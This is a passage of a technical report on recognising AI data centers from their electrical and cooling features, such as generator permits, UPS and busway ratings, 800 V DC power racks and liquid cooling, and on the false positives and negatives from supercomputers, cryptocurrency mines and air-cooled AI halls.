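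AI has made substations bigger without making them look different. The same is true of the smaller transformers beside each building. In one Microsoft building, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that each of five halls has 9.6 MW of IT power, with four 3 MVA transformers and four 3 MW generators outside. Many industries use transformers and generators of these sizes, so they are easy to buy. Counting them shows how much power a hall has, but not how densely its racks use it.

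### Backup generators as a measure of load

A generator at a large cloud campus typically supplies 2 to 3 MW. The engine of a 3 MW unit has over 4,000 horsepower, about as much as a locomotive, and usually burns diesel from tanks that hold enough for 24 to 48 hours. Because diesel exhaust pollutes the air, operators normally need an air quality permit that lists the number and size of the generators. These permits are often public, and they can reveal a site's peak load if its backup covers everything:

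generator-to-load ratio = working generator capacity / peak facility load

Each hall in the Microsoft building has 12 MW of generators and 9.6 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the hall's total load is 11.5 MW, so the ratio of generator capacity to load is just over 1, which is the conventional pattern.

Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak load, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers, though its methodology gives no typical ratio. *Inside the 800VDC Revolution* (Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang, 2026) reports that Microsoft's new designs have generators for only part of the load and that Meta is probably leaving them out of new sites entirely.

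Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the grid at its Fairwater site near Atlanta is reliable enough for the GPUs to do without on-site generation, UPS systems or duplicate supplies. The company puts the site's availability at 99.99%, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) estimates that the site has 636 MW of IT power, or about 760 MW of peak load at a PUE of 1.2. If generators covered only the equipment other than the GPUs, and that equipment made up a tenth of the load, the permit would list 76 MW of generator capacity. An analyst who assumed that generator capacity equaled peak load would then conclude that the site had 63 MW of IT power.

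Analysts can therefore more safely use a generator permit to set a minimum for facility power than to estimate it, and even for a minimum they need to subtract spares and generators for unbuilt phases. Other evidence can narrow the range. For OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

The ratio can be a marker when a separate estimate of the load is available. An estimate from the cooling plant can easily be off by a factor of 1.4, so an apparent ratio of 0.7 might really be 1. A ratio of 0.3 is much harder to explain as an error. It could indicate an AI training site, but also a cryptocurrency mine, a site with its own gas plant, or one with large batteries. Gas turbines also need an air permit, so an analyst has to check whether the turbines on the list are for backup or the main supply.

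Generators can also indicate the power density a company builds for. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count up to 36 generators at each of Meta's older H-shaped buildings and 34 at each of Google's buildings. Google's generators are larger and its buildings are less than half the size, so Google has more than three times the power per square foot. Meta demolished an H-shaped building during construction and replaced it with a denser design for AI. A change from a company's usual design may be better evidence of AI than high density at a company that has always built densely.

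### Uninterruptible power supplies and batteries

Conventional halls usually have central UPS units with 5 to 10 minutes of battery power. Generators take about a minute to start, and the rest of the battery time allows for failed starts. Building plans show the UPS and battery rooms, and equipment schedules list the UPS ratings. The UPS normally feeds only computing equipment, so its capacity needs no correction for PUE. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), a survey of owners and operators, defines a data center's IT capacity as its UPS capacity.

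Backup capacity still has to be subtracted from the total. If each of the Microsoft hall's four blocks has two UPS systems, and either one can carry the whole 2.4 MW block, the schedule adds up to 19.2 MW for a hall with 9.6 MW of IT power. Large cloud companies often use cheaper arrangements, such as 4N3R, in which any three of four power systems can carry the load, so three quarters of the total counts.

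Some new designs put the batteries elsewhere. Bontigui and colleagues describe medium-voltage UPS equipment at the grid connection of Applied Digital's 400 MW AI campus in North Dakota. Other sites have outdoor batteries that can carry the load for one to four hours, so they need fewer diesel generators. Batteries can also be inside the racks, but rack batteries don't indicate an AI data center. Google and Meta replaced central UPS systems with them years ago, partly because one battery per rack requires half the battery capacity of duplicate UPS systems.

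A central UPS isn't evidence that a data center is conventional, either. Bontigui and colleagues expect landlords to keep central UPSs because their tenants mix AI racks with storage, network equipment and ordinary servers.

### What redundancy levels show

Data centers with no spare power equipment are rare. Uptime Institute asked about the most common level of redundancy in each respondent's primary data center:

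| Redundancy | Power, 639 respondents | Cooling, 626 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2N (full duplicate) | 44% | 17% |
| N+2 (two spare units) | 14% | 27% |
| N+1 (one spare unit) | 40% | 52% |
| N (no spare) | 3% | 4% |

If 20% of AI halls had no spare power (an invented figure), the likelihood ratio would be about 7. But the data centers in the survey are a poor comparison group for a large, isolated site. Only 24% of respondents described a data center of 30 MW or more, the results don't separate AI halls from others, and the list of industries has no category for cryptocurrency mining.

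Low redundancy suits any work that can stop and restart with little loss. An AI training run regularly saves its progress, so a power cut loses the work done since the last save and the time needed to restart. The same applies to many scientific jobs on supercomputers and to film rendering, while a cryptocurrency mine loses only the income from the hours it is off. Such interruptions are unacceptable for a bank's payment system and for many AI services that answer users, so an AI hall may also have full redundancy.

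A drawing that shows two levels of redundancy in one hall may be more informative. An operator might duplicate the power supply to network and storage racks but not to GPU racks, as Microsoft's description of its Atlanta data center suggests. A cryptocurrency mine has much less equipment that would justify a duplicate supply.

### Busways and the current in each rack

Inside the hall, the important quantity is current, because it determines how thick the conductors must be. For a given rack power:

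three-phase AC current = power / (√3 × voltage × power factor)

DC current = power / voltage

At 415 V and a power factor of 0.95, a 10 kW rack draws 10,000 / (1.732 × 415 × 0.95), or about 15 A. The DC columns below show the current for the same power at the two voltages used or planned for use inside AI racks.

| Rack power | 415 V AC, three-phase | 54 V DC | 800 V DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | 15 A | 185 A | 13 A |
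| 135 kW | 200 A | 2,500 A | 170 A |
| 230 kW | 340 A | 4,300 A | 290 A |
| 600 kW | 880 A | 11,100 A | 750 A |

Older halls run a flexible cable from a PDU to each rack. Large cloud companies have long preferred overhead busways, in pairs, with a box above each rack that taps power from each busway. A busway alone is therefore no sign of AI. Its rating is more useful when a drawing also shows how many racks it feeds:

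highest average rack power = busway capacity / number of racks

ASHRAE gives busway ratings of 800 A, 1,200 A or more for large new halls. At 415 V, a 1,200 A busway derated to 80% can carry about 656 kW. That is enough for 65 racks of 10 kW, but for only four GB300 racks or two Vera Rubin racks. If the busway feeds a row of 26 racks, they can average at most 25 kW each. A second busway doesn't raise this limit if each has to carry the whole row when the other fails.

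An inspector can also count the power cords. A conventional rack usually has two, one from each supply. Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a data sheet for a 110 kW unit, shows two cords per shelf, each carrying up to 96 A. A rack with four such shelves would have eight cords.

The number of cords doesn't show whether the supply is redundant. At 415 V, one 96 A cord carries about 66 kW, so a shelf at full output needs both. When four shelves share a 227 kW load, each supplies only about 57 kW and could run on one cord. The electrical drawing is needed to show whether the two cords come from separate supplies.

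Currents on data sheets need checking as well. Flex lists the shelf's output as 354 A at 52 V, or only 18 kW, but 354 A is the current from one of its six power supplies. The whole shelf delivers about 2,100 A.

### Why power conversion is leaving the rack

AC busways can deliver 340 A to a rack, so a 230 kW rack doesn't require a new kind of building supply. The tighter limit is inside the rack, where power shelves convert AC to about 54 V DC and a vertical copper bar, the busbar, carries it to the servers. The Vera Rubin rack's liquid-cooled busbar is rated at 5,000 A, according to Electronic Design's *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level*. At Flex's full-load voltage of 52 V, the busbar can carry 260 kW, not much more than the rack's 227 kW.

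At higher powers, 54 V power equipment no longer fits in the rack. NVIDIA calculates that a 1 MW rack at this voltage would need up to 200 kg of copper busbar and 64 rack units of power shelves, more than the height of a typical rack. Raising the voltage to 800 V cuts the current by a factor of about 15. Heat loss in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so the same busbar would lose about 1/220 as much energy, but designers use most of that gain to make the conductors thinner.

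Higher voltage also lets the same amount of copper carry more power between the building's supply and the racks. If the copper in three 415 V AC conductors were used to make two 800 V DC conductors, with the same current per unit of copper, the DC pair would carry about 76% more power, assuming an AC power factor of 0.95. NVIDIA gives a figure of 85%.

The first step in the change is a separate power rack, often called a sidecar, which stands in the row beside the computing racks. It takes 415 V AC from the ordinary busway and sends out 800 V DC through cables. It can also hold batteries and capacitors. Bontigui and colleagues expect it to cost $400,000 to $500,000, about ten times as much as standard AC power equipment for racks, so power racks should stand out in purchase records. The transformers, switchgear and central UPS can stay as they are, so there is no sign of the change outside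 the building.

High-voltage DC distribution has two main versions. NVIDIA's uses two conductors 800 V apart. A design that Google, Meta and Microsoft published through the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares hardware designs, normally uses three, at +400 V, −400 V and a midpoint. A drawing marked "±400 V DC" therefore suggests that the site doesn't use NVIDIA's standard power rack. It may still use NVIDIA's chips, because a Vera Rubin rack can run on either supply. That rack converts the power to about 50 V internally, whereas the planned Kyber rack takes 800 V to its server trays and can't run directly from AC.

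Power racks can distort a density estimate because they occupy rack positions on a floor plan but do no computing. NVIDIA's 660 kW power rack could feed two Vera Rubin racks at 227 kW each. Counting the power rack as a third computing rack would lower the average to 151 kW, a figure that could be mistaken for the GB300 generation's.

### What is running in late 2026

NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*, published in August 2026, acknowledges that most existing AI data centers use AC distribution. Two sites reportedly run on 800 V DC. Tom's Hardware's *China deploys 'world's first' 800-volt DC power system* reported in November 2026 that Envision Energy has a commercial system running at its data center in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. NAND Research, an analyst firm, lists Foxconn's 40 MW Kaohsiung-1 in Taiwan as already operating on 800 V DC, which casts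 doubt on Envision's claim to be first.

Sources disagree about when power racks will arrive in volume. NVIDIA announced its rack for the second half of 2026, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* gives the third quarter as the target for production. Chen's *Nvidia 800V HVDC enters production in 1Q27, Delta set for 2Q ramp* (2026), published a month earlier, puts the start in early 2027. Bontigui and colleagues expect Google and Meta to move first, starting in late 2026 or early 2027. A power rack in a working hall this December is plausible but would be an early example.

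Later stages are still plans. StorageReview reports a third-quarter 2027 target for power centers that supply whole rows. In the final stage, 4.8 MW power blocks would supply entire halls with DC. NVIDIA aims by 2029 to feed them through solid-state transformers, which use power electronics to convert medium voltage directly to 800 V DC. Bontigui and colleagues mention Chinese press reports of 2.4 MW solid-state transformers already in data centers, but as of May 2026 no supplier had finished US safety certification for this use. Chen reports a SemiAnalysis forecast that large-scale use of NVIDIA's 800 V design could be delayed from 2027 to beyond 2028.

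Much of the other equipment in the news is still being demonstrated. NVIDIA showed 800 V DC in its own laboratory in July 2026 (Roach, 2026, *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*). Several manufacturers exhibited liquid-cooled power shelves at OCP's October meeting (Miller, 2026, *Liquid Cooling is Coming to the Power Shelf*). These shelves would need coolant pipes to every power rack, so in future a coolant pipe to a rack might not mean that the rack contains chips.

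Permits may help distinguish installed equipment from plans. Bontigui and colleagues expect the US electrical code to cover 800 V DC only from 2029, and perhaps only partly. Until then, each site needs special approval from the local authority, which should leave records. A completed inspection is much better evidence of installation than a drawing, since an owner may label a building "800 V ready" years before buying the equipment.

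### Equipment that smooths the load

Designers add energy storage to keep the synchronized power swings of AI training from reaching the grid. What distinguishes this equipment from ordinary backup is how long its stored energy lasts:

duration = stored energy / power

Capacitors in or near the rack handle power changes lasting milliseconds. Each power supply in Flex's shelf stores more than 1,200 J and can deliver pulses of up to 150% of its rated 18.4 kW. That is at least 65 J per kilowatt, while a power supply that only has to bridge a 20-millisecond interruption needs 20 J per kilowatt. The four shelves together store about 29 kJ, enough to run a 227 kW rack for 0.13 seconds. This can absorb rapid swings in the GPUs' power draw but would be almost useless as backup. Electronic Design reports that the Vera Rubin rack has 20 times the energy storage of the previous version.

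Rack batteries can supply power for seconds to minutes and can serve both purposes. Bontigui and colleagues describe 110 kW shelves from Delta, each with 80 kW of battery power, so a power rack with six shelves has 480 kW of battery power. Storage can also take up space otherwise used to supply the load. In one of Meta's earlier designs, filling half the battery slots with capacitors cuts a power rack's usable capacity from 800 kW to about 400 kW.

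Outdoor batteries, usually in rows of containers, are the easiest electrical feature to see but the least specific to AI data centers. ASHRAE says they absorb the jump from idle to 50 MW when a training job starts, but they also provide ordinary backup, and grid operators and solar farms use the same containers. For a 10 MW hall, 5 to 10 minutes of UPS battery is about 0.8 to 1.7 MWh, while a one-to-four-hour system is 10 to 40 MWh. A schedule that lists several megawatts of storage but only a few kilowatt-hours suggests the storage is there to smooth power swings. The main exception to rule out is flywheels, which some conventional data centers use to bridge the seconds before a generator starts.

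An AI hall may have little of this equipment, because software can do part of its job. Microsoft combines on-site storage with software and controls on the GPUs at Fairwater, according to w.media's *Microsoft launches “planet-scale AI superfactory” in Atlanta*.

### Which electrical features point to accelerators

Like the ranking of indoor signs, the one below is a judgement, not a measurement.

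| Electrical feature | Best record or view | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Power shelves or busbars for a named accelerator rack | Purchase records, inspection | Accelerators, unless the parts are spares or for testing |
| 800 V or ±400 V DC supply to racks | Drawings, local approvals, inspection | Very probably accelerators |
| Capacitors sized for rapid load swings | Data sheets, equipment schedules | Probably accelerators |
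| Busways and cords for racks above 100 kW | Drawings, inspection | Accelerators or a supercomputer |
| Single supply to most racks, duplicate supply to a few | Drawings | Interruptible computing, often AI training |
| Generator-to-load ratio far below 1 | Air permits with a separate load estimate | Interruptible load, or another source of backup |
| Rack batteries without a central UPS | Drawings, inspection | A large cloud company's design |
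| Large outdoor batteries | Imagery, permits | Backup, smoothing or grid services |
| Substations, transformers and rows of generators | Imagery, utility filings, permits | Size only |

High-voltage DC is one of the stronger signs of an AI data center because ordinary racks have little use for it. A 10 kW rack needs only 185 A at 54 V, which a modest busbar can carry, and the OCP design is for racks of 100 kW to 1 MW. StorageReview notes that storage, network switches and cooling equipment stay on AC even in halls with NVIDIA's power racks. But there are so few installations as of late 2026 that the absence of 800 V DC is almost no evidence that a hall is conventional.

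## How often the signs mislead: dense facilities without AI and AI halls without liquid cooling

High rack density and liquid cooling are useful markers of AI data centers only if few conventional ones have them. Nobody appears to have published a count of AI and conventional halls with each feature. Surveys of data center operators are the closest substitute and give a rough idea of how often each marker would mislead.

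### How rare dense racks are

The most useful figures come from the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026). The survey ran online in April and May 2026, and 801 owners and operators of data centers answered at least one question. Just over half were in North America and Europe, and nearly a quarter worked for companies that run data centers for other organizations.

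Respondents gave the most common rack density in their data center, and the average passed 11 kW for the first time, up from 9 kW in 2025. A few very dense sites caused most of the increase. Without the sites whose typical racks exceed 30 kW, the average rose only from 7.5 to 7.8 kW. Those dense sites make up about 6% of the sample, so their typical racks must average roughly 60 kW to produce the overall figure. The most common answer was still 4 to 5 kW, from 28% of respondents.

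A separate question asked about the densest rack in the building:

| Rack density | Typical rack, 679 respondents | Densest rack, 676 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 kW | 94% | 76% |
| 30 to 49 kW | 3% | 11% |
| 50 kW or more | 3% | 13% |

About three quarters of the facilities with a rack above 50 kW therefore have typical racks below that level. A single rack above 50 kW is weak evidence of an AI hall, though many rows of them are much better evidence.

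The survey also puts an upper bound on how often density can mislead. Even if none of the sites with typical racks above 50 kW were AI sites, the false positive rate would be only about 3%. If half of all AI halls had such racks (an assumed figure), the likelihood ratio would be at least 0.50 / 0.03, or about 17. For a single rack above 50 kW, the false positive rate could be as high as 13%, so even if 90% of AI halls had one, the ratio could be as low as about 7. Both ratios apply only to facilities like those in the survey.

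Rack density below 50 kW is a poor guide to whether a facility runs AI. In a survey, 59% of respondents said business software, such as databases, drives their densest racks, 27% named scientific and engineering computing, and 21% each named AI training and AI inference. Respondents could choose several answers, and a site whose densest rack draws 8 kW counted as much as one with a 130 kW rack. Donnellan and colleagues found that business software was the most common driver below 50 kW, while scientific computing and AI training were the most common above it. Chris Brown, Uptime Institute's chief technical officer, put the change at a lower density, saying business software was the main driver at facilities below about 30 kW (Dubie, 2026, *Most corporate IT is off premises*).

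### Facilities are not megawatts

These percentages count each facility once, whatever its size. If there were 97 conventional data centers of 5 MW each and three AI sites of 200 MW each, AI would account for 3% of the facilities but 55% of the power. An analyst should therefore start with much lower odds of AI for a building picked from a business directory than for a 200 MW site picked from a satellite image.

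The sample probably under-represents the companies that own most AI chips. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a Chinese news report, cites an Epoch AI estimate that five US cloud companies controlled about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Staff at very large technology companies took part in the survey, but only 3% of the participants who named an industry chose software or cloud services. Donnellan and colleagues describe dedicated AI facilities as still few compared with conventional ones. That is true of the number of buildings, but AI could still use a large share of the power at new sites.

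### How common liquid cooling is

The latest public figures on cooling are a year older, from a survey Uptime Institute ran from April to June 2025. In its *DLC adoption remains slow and steady* (2025), 22% of 512 respondents said their organization used direct liquid cooling, which includes both cold plates and immersion, while 75% said it used air units around the edge of the room. A newer edition, the institute's *2026 Cooling Systems Survey* (2026), had 1,034 respondents, but the company restricts access to the results.

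The 22% is the share of organizations that use any liquid cooling, so an organization counts even if only one of its 20 halls is liquid-cooled. The share of conventional halls with liquid cooling is therefore probably well below 22%, especially since some of the liquid-cooled halls are AI halls. If 70% of AI halls and 10% of conventional halls used liquid cooling, it would be seven times as common in AI halls, a likelihood ratio of 7. Both percentages are guesses, but a ratio around 7 fits the survey better than 2 or 50.

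High density is the main reason operators give for adopting liquid cooling, and 69% of survey respondents named it in 2025. Dense computing without AI is therefore the most important source of false positives, and supercomputers are the densest example.

### Supercomputers

LineShine, a supercomputer at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, uses a Chinese general-purpose processor called the LX2 and has no separate accelerators. It entered the TOP500, the standard twice-yearly ranking of the fastest supercomputers, at number one in June 2026 and was still first in November. The table calculates its power per cabinet from the total power in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) and the number of cabinets in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026).

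| Machine | Separate or built-in GPU accelerators | Power | Cabinets | Power per cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | No | 42.2 MW | about 90 | about 470 kW |
| El Capitan, US | Yes | 29.7 MW | 90 | 330 kW |
| Frontier, US | Yes | 24.6 MW | 74 | 330 kW |
| Fugaku, Japan | No | 29.9 MW | 432 | 69 kW |

LineShine's average is too high if some of the power goes to other equipment. index.vn lists 92 computing cabinets and 36 network cabinets, and dividing the power equally among all 128 gives 330 kW each. Each computing cabinet holds 256 nodes with two processors each, and Dongarra gives 690 W per processor, for a total of 353 kW before memory and networking. A computing cabinet therefore probably draws between 350 and 470 kW, well above the 227 kW of a Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA's densest in production.

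LineShine uses liquid cooling, as do El Capitan and Frontier, which belong to HPE's fanless Cray EX line. An analyst relying on density, CDUs and pipes would classify all three as AI halls. That would be correct for El Capitan and Frontier, whatever they are used for. Frontier has 9,408 nodes with four AMD accelerators each, or about 37,600 chips.

Only supercomputers without accelerators are false positives, and they are now a minority. On the November TOP500 list, 291 of 500 systems have accelerators, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), a Russian-language report. Among the top ten, only LineShine and Fugaku lack them. Most of the other 207 systems without accelerators are too small to resemble a large AI hall. The machine in 500th place reaches 2.857 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second).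 At Fugaku's efficiency, it would draw about 190 kW in total, less than one Vera Rubin rack.

Size therefore helps distinguish these supercomputers from AI data centers. No top-ten machine with a published power figure draws more than 42.2 MW, so a dense, liquid-cooled site of 300 MW is very unlikely to be a supercomputer of this kind. Below about 50 MW, the owner is a better clue. The usual operators of supercomputers are national laboratories, universities and weather services, which generally publicize their machines. The TOP500 list alone can't rule out AI use at a site. Owners submit results voluntarily, and LineShine was absent from the list until it took first place. The list also includes commercial AI hardware, such as Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system with H100 GPUs.

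The decisive feature is the chip under the cold plate, which an inspector can identify by opening a server. If the owner allows tests but not disassembly, benchmarks can help. The TOP500 ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, while a companion benchmark, HPL-MxP, allows the lower precision at which AI chips are much faster. The HPL-MxP score is 3.6 times the TOP500 score for LineShine, 4.5 times for Fugaku, 9.6 times for El Capitan and 24.4 times for a SoftBank system built from NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. TOP500 (2026) attributes LineShine's modest gain to its CPU-only design. A high ratio is good evidence of accelerators, but a low ratio is weaker evidence of their absence because an owner could hide them by deliberately running the test badly.

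LineShine also shows that processors are becoming harder to distinguish from accelerators. Its LX2 chips contain units for matrix arithmetic, the main operation in AI, and have fast memory in the same package. Dongarra reports that the machine can train and run AI models, and gives a theoretical peak of 40.2 quintillion 8-bit operations per second. By Epoch AI's conversion, that equals about 20,000 H100s, roughly half of what 42 MW of actual H100s would provide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists four features of an AI chip: low-precision arithmetic, matrix units, high-bandwidth memory and past use in training a notable AI model. The LX2 has at least the first three. LineShine counts as conventional if an AI hall must have specialized chips, but a treaty that limits computing capacity could not safely ignore it.

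### Cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency mines are a bigger source of false positives than supercomputers at large sites. The 42 MW LineShine is much smaller than the 500 MW mines in the US government count or the 700 MW mine in Rockdale, Texas. Most mining machines use air cooling, but some mines submerge them in fluid or run water through them, which adds pumps, heat exchangers and dry coolers. No published count shows how many mines do this. Uptime Institute's surveys have no category for mining, so the false positive rates above are probably too low in regions with many mines.

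Inside the building, the network equipment distinguishes a cryptocurrency mine from an AI hall. Mining chips perform one calculation over and over, and each machine works independently and receives only small instructions, so an ordinary network cable is enough. Accelerators that train a model together exchange data constantly. In Schneider Electric's design for GB200 racks, half of the 96 racks hold network equipment, while a mine would have almost none. An inspector can see the difference in minutes, and purchase records for high-speed switches and optical cables can show it without a visit.

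The pattern of electricity use may help distinguish a crypto mine from an AI data center. A miner can switch off when power is expensive and lose only a few hours' income, while the owner of much costlier AI hardware has a stronger reason to keep it running. A site whose load repeatedly collapses during price spikes is therefore more likely to be a mine. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some AI operators also agree to reduce their load when the grid is short of power. Utility records would show the pattern best, but repeated thermal images might also show it. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports SatVu's claim that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day.

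### Liquid-cooled general servers

Ordinary servers can use direct-to-chip cooling too. Uptime Institute's *Fewer operators cite sustainability as DLC driver* (2025) mentions two benefits that don't depend on AI. The cooling lets processors run above their normal speed, which a trading firm might want, and it can reject heat without chillers or water, which a cloud company might want.

Power per server is the best way to tell these general-purpose servers from AI servers. Uptime Institute's *Lower density brings server efficiency and cooling gains* (2026) forecasts that future two-processor servers will approach 2 kW under heavy load, compared with 14.5 kW for NVIDIA's B300 server. A rack of 32 such two-processor servers would draw up to 64 kW, which is in the range where density is ambiguous but far less than a rack of 72 GPUs draws. Power per server can be calculated by dividing the power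 per rack in the CDU schedule by the number of servers on the rack drawing. If the result is about 2 kW, the liquid is almost certainly cooling general-purpose processors.

The words "liquid cooling" in a brochure or lease prove little without more detail. In *Exploring Liquid Cooling for Next-Gen Business Applications*, a blog post from the colocation company Equinix, Read and Schulz (2023) list "augmented air" as a liquid cooling approach alongside immersion and direct-to-chip. "Augmented air" usually refers to rear doors and similar equipment, which cool air rather than chips.

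### AI halls with ordinary racks

The opposite error is to rule out AI because a hall's racks look ordinary. Uptime Institute (2025) found that roughly a third of the owners and operators it surveyed did some AI training or inference. That same year, only 19% had any rack of 30 kW or more. Even if all of those ran AI, about one operator in seven did AI work in a data center with no rack that dense, unless the work was done at another of its sites. Much of this AI use was small and cautious, so few of these facilities would count as AI halls, but it shows how easily accelerators fit into an ordinary room.

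AI servers can also fill a whole hall at conventional rack densities. Ten megawatts can power about 980 DGX H100 servers, which hold 7,840 GPUs. Packed four to a rack, they fill 245 racks that draw 41 kW each and stand out clearly. With one server per rack, they fill 980 racks that draw 10.2 kW each, and the hall looks like the quarter of surveyed facilities whose typical racks draw between 8 and 15 kW. Spreading the servers out this way requires longer network cables and, at 2.5 to 3 square meters per rack, increases the floor area from about 600–700 square meters to 2,500–2,900. An ordinary company has good reason to avoid these costs unless its room can't cool denser racks, but a government hiding chips from inspectors might accept them, since the servers cost far more than the floor space.

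Complete racks such as the GB200 NVL72 can't be thinned out this way, and Rubin GPUs have no air-cooled version. Air-cooled AI halls should therefore become a smaller share of new construction, but they will remain a large part of the existing stock for some time. Pilz and colleagues found that the H100 accounted for more than half of the computing performance in their dataset by July 2024. Some H100 clusters use liquid cooling, but NVIDIA's standard server for the chip is air-cooled. The problem also affects newer hardware, such as air-cooled B300 servers and Amazon's air-cooled design for Trainium3.

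An inspector can recognize such a hall by its servers and cables. A DGX H100 is eight rack units tall, several times the height of an ordinary server, and a rack with only one has a lot of empty space. The server typically has a fast network port for every GPU, so even a 10 kW rack has a thick bundle of optical cables. If the inspector has only documents, the repeated 10.2 kW loads may be the only clue.

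Rear doors create a similar false negative. A rear door with fans can cool a rack of four H100 servers drawing 41 kW, so a hall can hold thousands of accelerators without CDUs or cold plates. Comparing air-handling capacity with IT power doesn't identify such a hall either, because the doors count as air handling and the ratio is near 100%, as in a conventional hall. The presence of rear doors is only weak evidence of AI. In Uptime Institute's 2025 cooling survey, 32% of respondents reported close-coupled cooling, a category that normally includes rear doors and in-row coolers. The doors' capacity is more informative, since few conventional halls need 40 kW or more of cooling at every rack.

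### Amazon's standard buildings

Amazon's data centers are the best-known case of AI halls that are hard to identify from outdoor cooling equipment. Its standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to include the rest of the servers and the network. Assuming each chip draws 500 W, 30,000 chips would therefore need about 26 MW. That is a substantial AI site, but an analyst looking for rows of large fans would find none to measure.

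Epoch AI leaves these buildings out of its cooling model because overhead images show too little of their cooling systems. It identifies them by their shape. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched satellite images of the area for cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon data center it already knew in Indiana. This method identifies the owner quickly, but the owner's identity is only limited evidence of AI use, because Amazon also runs one of the world's largest conventional clouds. A building of the same design full of ordinary servers would look the same from outside, so the exterior has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of AI use.

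Better evidence has to come from Amazon's own statements, delivery records or the racks' electrical drawings. An oblique photograph of the walls could improve only the power estimate.

Epoch AI considers AI data centers without a clear outdoor cooling footprint rare, and expects Amazon's standard design to become less viable as racks get denser. Both points are reasonable for new buildings, but these data centers may not be so rare when counted by chips, because Amazon is among the largest owners of AI hardware. An inspector who searched a country only for large outdoor fans could miss most of Amazon's AI data centers there.

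### Whether liquid cooling will stay specific to dense computing

How well liquid cooling identifies AI halls in future depends on whether conventional halls adopt it. Uptime Institute's *Liquid cooling will not outgrow its high-density niche* (2026) argues that they mostly won't, mainly because manufacturers have concentrated on maximum performance for AI training hardware and done little about the operational problems that put off everyone else. In the 2025 cooling survey, respondents named a lack of standards (39%), cost (38%) and reliability (35%) as the biggest barriers.

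Cost also favors air cooling at lower densities. A May 2026 Uptime Institute article on lower-density servers estimates that support for liquid cooling adds roughly 5 to 10% to the capital cost of a new data center, and more in an existing one. It cites an industry consensus that liquid cooling becomes necessary or worthwhile at 20 to 30 kW per rack. Liquid cooling also leaves less time to react to a failure. A room with racks under 10 kW can go several minutes without cooling, while servers with cold plates typically tolerate only a few seconds without flow, so the operator may have to put pumps on battery power.

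For ordinary servers, a taller case with bigger fans and heat sinks is a cheaper alternative to liquid cooling. In one comparison of nearly identical HPE servers, the one-unit model used about 30% more power than the two-unit model at low load. Taller cases can keep air cooling practical even as processors get hotter, but fewer servers fit in each rack.

Rack densities are rising too slowly to require a change soon. Outside the very dense sites, the average typical rack density rose by 0.3 kW, or 4%, between 2025 and 2026. At that rate, it would take about 24 years to go from 7.8 to 20 kW. Density in new racks is higher, at around 10 kW, but would still take almost 18 years to reach 20 kW at the same rate.

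Read and Schulz expect liquid cooling to reach business computing sooner, and note that server makers' direct-to-chip systems now fit standard cabinets. Equinix sells space for such equipment, so it has an interest in that outcome. Uptime Institute gives a better argument for the same view in its article, conceding that liquid cooling could lower the cost of new buildings if server makers standardized on it. A few cloud companies design their own servers and buy them in enormous numbers, so they could make that change without waiting for the rest of the industry. They would have a reason to do so on AI campuses, where the pumps and warm-water pipes are already in place. Operator surveys cover these companies least well, so the change could be well under way before it appeared in the survey percentages.

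The evidence suggests that liquid cooling will remain a niche in ordinary operators' non-AI halls for at least the next several years, but this is much less clear for the largest cloud companies. Its spread matters mainly because it would make liquid cooling weaker evidence of AI. Suppose 90% of new AI halls use liquid cooling. If 5% of other new halls also use it, the likelihood ratio is 18. If that share rises to 30%, the ratio falls to 3, and an analyst would need to rely more on rack power above 100 kW. Even a rack of 32 two-kilowatt servers draws only 64 kW.

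The absence of liquid cooling would remain informative in either case, with a ratio of 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.11, at the lower share and 0.10 / 0.70, or about 0.14, at the higher one. The age of the hall matters more. If only half of the AI halls built in 2023 used liquid cooling, compared with 5% of other halls, the ratio would be 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.5. An air-cooled hall from 2023 is therefore much harder to rule out as an AI hall than one designed for the chips of 2026. All of these percentages are illustrative, and a small survey of halls whose contents are known would improve them considerably.

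## Mixed, converted and modular buildings

The signs above work best when one company designs a whole building for one kind of equipment, but plenty of AI hardware runs elsewhere. Uptime Institute's *No single hosting model dominates AI training* (2026) reports that organizations spread their training work across several types of facility. These include halls built to accept any kind of rack, older halls and factory-built modules. Each type shows only some of the usual signs.

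### Halls built for either air or liquid

Owners often have to order cooling equipment before they know what a hall will contain. Amazon says the right balance of liquid and air cooling can change while a data center is being built, so its designs allow it to add liquid cooling only where needed. In *Agile AI architectures*, Google's Ranganathan and Vahdat call a data center "fungible" if it can switch between uses.

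Meta considered buildings dedicated to AI but decided against them, according to DCD's *How Meta redesigned its data centers for the AI era*, written as the company broke ground on the first building of its new design. At the time, 95% of its infrastructure supported traditional work. The new design cools GPUs with liquid and ordinary servers with air, and its power system can feed rows of widely different densities. The maximum under consideration was 400 to 500 kW per row, enough for three GB200 racks or more than 40 ordinary racks of 10 kW, so a row's electrical rating doesn't show which kind of rack it feeds.

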